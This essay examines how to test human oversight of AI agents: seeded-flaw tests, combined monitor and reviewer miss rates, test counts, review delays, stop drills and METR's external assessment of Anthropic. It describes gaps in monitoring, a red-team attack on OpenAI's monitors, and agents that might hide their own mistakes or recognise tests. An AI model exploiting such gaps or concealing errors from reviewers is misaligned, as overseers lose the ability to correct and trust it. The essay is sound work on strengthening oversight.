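Five samples are too few to detect a moderate problem reliably. A laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong on average would still pass a given round about 74% of the time. It would probably fail eventually, and a laboratory that fails two rounds out of three can lose the right to perform that test. This penalty is an advantage over most proposals for AI oversight, which would require a company to report its reviewers' miss rate but wouldn't bar it from relying on reviewers who miss too much.

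Testing approvals of AI research is harder than either precedent. People who test airport screening know what a gun looks like, and people who test laboratories know what their samples contain. To plant a flawed plan for a training run, a tester has to understand the research well enough to write one that looks sensible but isn't.

### Flaws that the monitors never flag

Because people at AI companies see mostly what automated monitors choose for them, a measure of human review has to include the flaws that never reach a person. Let *f* be the share of flaws that the monitors flag, *a* the share of flagged flaws that people catch, and *b* the share of unflagged flaws that people catch. The share that everyone misses is then:

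f(1 − a) + (1 − f)(1 − b)

Suppose a tester plants 100 flaws, the monitors flag 90 of them, and people catch 80% of those. People miss 18 of the flagged flaws. They also miss nearly all of the ten unflagged ones, because they almost never look at unflagged work. The combined miss rate is about 28%, even though the monitors and the people each looked fairly good on their own.

A company that planted flaws only in its reviewers' queue would report a miss rate of 20%, which covers only flagged flaws. Even if it trained its reviewers to catch every one of those, 10% of all flaws would still get through because the monitors don't flag them. To lower that figure, the company would have to improve the monitors or have people check some unflagged work.

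The value of a also depends on the automated steps before review, not just on the reviewers' skill. At Anthropic, automated filters and summaries let only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reach a person. Anthropic hasn't extensively tested those steps, which matters because people could catch 80% of the flagged flaws only if the filters passed on at least 80% of them. Engineers who read an agent's code for their own purposes may catch some unflagged flaws, so b may be somewhat above zero.

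### How many tests are enough

A reviewer who catches every planted flaw may have been lucky. If her true miss rate is *m*, the chance that she misses none of *n* independent flaws is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is roughly 3/*n*.

| Planted flaws, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
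|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of flaws therefore takes about 300 tests without a single miss, or about 470 if she misses one. At one planted invoice a week, the manufacturer would need almost six years for 300 tests, and it would probably have replaced the agent by then. The calculation also assumes that the planted flaws resemble real ones, since a reviewer who catches 300 clumsy forgeries might still miss a good one.

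An insurer with thousands of claims a day can run 300 tests quickly. An AI laboratory that approves fourteen large training runs in a year can't, and nobody could hide hundreds of fake proposals among fourteen real ones. Even if all fourteen proposals had been tests and the chief scientist had refused every one, she might still miss 19% of bad proposals.

Because these decisions are so rare and serious, an inspector has to examine each real one closely. The record of objections that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would help, because the inspector could ask the chief scientist why she went ahead despite the objections and check her answer against the evidence she had. This can expose a careless decision but can't provide a reliable miss rate. Nobody could comply with a law that required a proven miss rate of 1% for such decisions.

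### How long people take to respond

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report "time-to-review-and-patch", which adds together the time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix. Reporting each part separately would help, since nearly all of OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour delay came after a person had started looking.

Anthropic has reported that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days during early deployments. An agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour could take 336,000 in a week, so a review that late may improve the next system but is not a way to stop the one already running.

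A government could also use the measure to detect when a company's reviewers can't keep up. In Pistillo and colleagues' example, an incident produces 5,000 flags, but people can review only 50 transcripts a week. Clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks, during which the agents could keep acting and causing more flags.

They concede that staff could work faster in an emergency. The example also assumes that a person must look at every flag. At Anthropic's usual ratio, the filters would send people only two or three of the 5,000 flags, and there would be no backlog. But during a serious incident, a company may have good reason to distrust its filters, and would then want people to read everything.

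Companies could improve the figure without improving oversight. They could make the monitors less sensitive, which would mean fewer flags but more missed flaws. Or they could let AI agents resolve flags without a person, and Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report those cases separately. An average or median can also hide the worst cases. If people resolve 95 flags in ten minutes each and five in three days each, the median is ten minutes.

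### Stop drills

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". A drill can test it. An outside observer picks the time, triggers a realistic alert and measures how long it takes for every copy of the system to stop. The observer might find that the switch misses some copies, or that the engineer on duty doesn't know she is allowed to use it.

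A company can make a drill easy by announcing it in advance, having senior staff wait by their phones, or stopping a test copy that no customer uses. The rule for seeded flaws also applies to drills, so even twelve successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

A drill also can't show that people would use the power when doing so had serious downsides. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA's officials knew how to use that power, so a drill would not have revealed the problem.

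Drills with a real cost would be more convincing. For example, the manufacturer could halt its invoice agent without warning on the last day for early-payment discounts. If the finance director overruled the halt within five minutes to save the discounts, the observer would learn that the director actually holds the authority.

### What METR could verify at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how much an outsider can examine when a company cooperates. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined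 a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

| Question | What METR concluded | What remained unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic improving its models faster than before? | Probably about twice as fast on well-specified tasks; 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising | Whether the gains carry over to open-ended work |
| What explains the acceleration? | Faster growth in training computing doesn't; AI accounts for perhaps 80% | The 80% is a subjective estimate |
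| How does Anthropic divide its computing between capabilities and safety? | Nothing, because Anthropic dropped the check partway through | The whole question |
| Can people at Anthropic still refuse or stop what its agents do? | METR was studying the pace of research | The whole question |

By one estimate, benchmark scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the first estimate to 1.4.

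Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models. It had tried unreleased models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

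The terms of outside review have varied even at one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, whereas it heavily redacted METR's November assessment. Anthropic had announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". It explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Under this arrangement, evaluators see the private evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

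Weeks later, on 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

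Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold the results of authority tests or the names of decision owners. A company can publish how many flaws an outsider planted, how many its reviewers caught and how long it took to stop the system without revealing how it trains a model. It would have to keep the test cases secret and might have to withhold which kinds of flaw its reviewers miss most.

### Reviewers who recognise a test

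Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded flaw tests probably overstate how well a system detects real problems, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. In clinical laboratories, staff usually know which samples are tests, and the rules have to require them to treat those samples normally.

Planting flaws also makes them more common, and people are worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If real sabotage appears in one code change in a million and a tester plants it in one in fifty, reviewers may catch a much larger share of it during the test than in their normal work.

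Reviewers' awareness that they are being tested can be useful if the tests never stop. A screener who expects a projected image of a weapon at any moment has a reason to keep looking, so she will be looking when a real weapon arrives. Permanent testing at a low rate may therefore protect people better than an annual audit, even though it overestimates how well reviewers would perform without it.

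### When the system prepares its own approval

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority from real authority in 1997. Pistillo and colleagues cite their observation that people responsible for approving proposals tend to accept what their agents have prepared. Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates, but an AI agent is in the same position when it writes the file a person uses to decide whether to approve its proposal.

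This complicates testing, because the result depends on where the tester puts the flaw. Suppose the invoice agent summarises each file for the finance manager. If the tester alters the summary, the test measures whether she reads it. If the tester alters the original invoice, the agent may notice and warn her, and she will pass because of the warning. If the agent leaves the flaw out of its summary, she will fail unless she opens the invoice.

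An agent that reliably warns the finance manager during a test might not warn her about its own mistake. It might also recognise the planted flaw as a test. In a more demanding version, the company would instruct a copy of the agent to argue for the flawed payment, much as Anthropic's researchers secretly assigned their agent a preference in the farming trial. If the finance manager still refuses because she phoned the supplier, her authority doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. If she approves the payment, the company has learned, without losing money, that her authority does depend on it.

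### Authority that fades after the audit

A test result describes the people and software involved at the time of the test. In a separate exercise, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. They published their results on 22 October, but these described the system as it was on or before 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working system, but METR hadn't verified this.

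AI can change a lot in three months at the current pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A new model may make different mistakes from the ones reviewers have learned to spot. The reviewers change too, as experienced people leave and those who remain lose practice or take on more cases.

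The supervisor's own authority can also shrink. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that exceptions in a contract granting access could grow until they cover the parts that matter. To test a supervisor's independence, they ask who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. An inspector could repeat these questions at every visit, since the answers may have changed without any change to the organisation chart.

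A fixed expiry date, like that of a car inspection, suits AI systems poorly because one software update can change a system more than a year of ordinary use does. A certificate that people still hold authority over the invoice agent could instead name the model version, the weekly number of approvals and the approver. It would lapse if the manufacturer installed a new model, doubled the finance manager's caseload or gave her job to somebody else.
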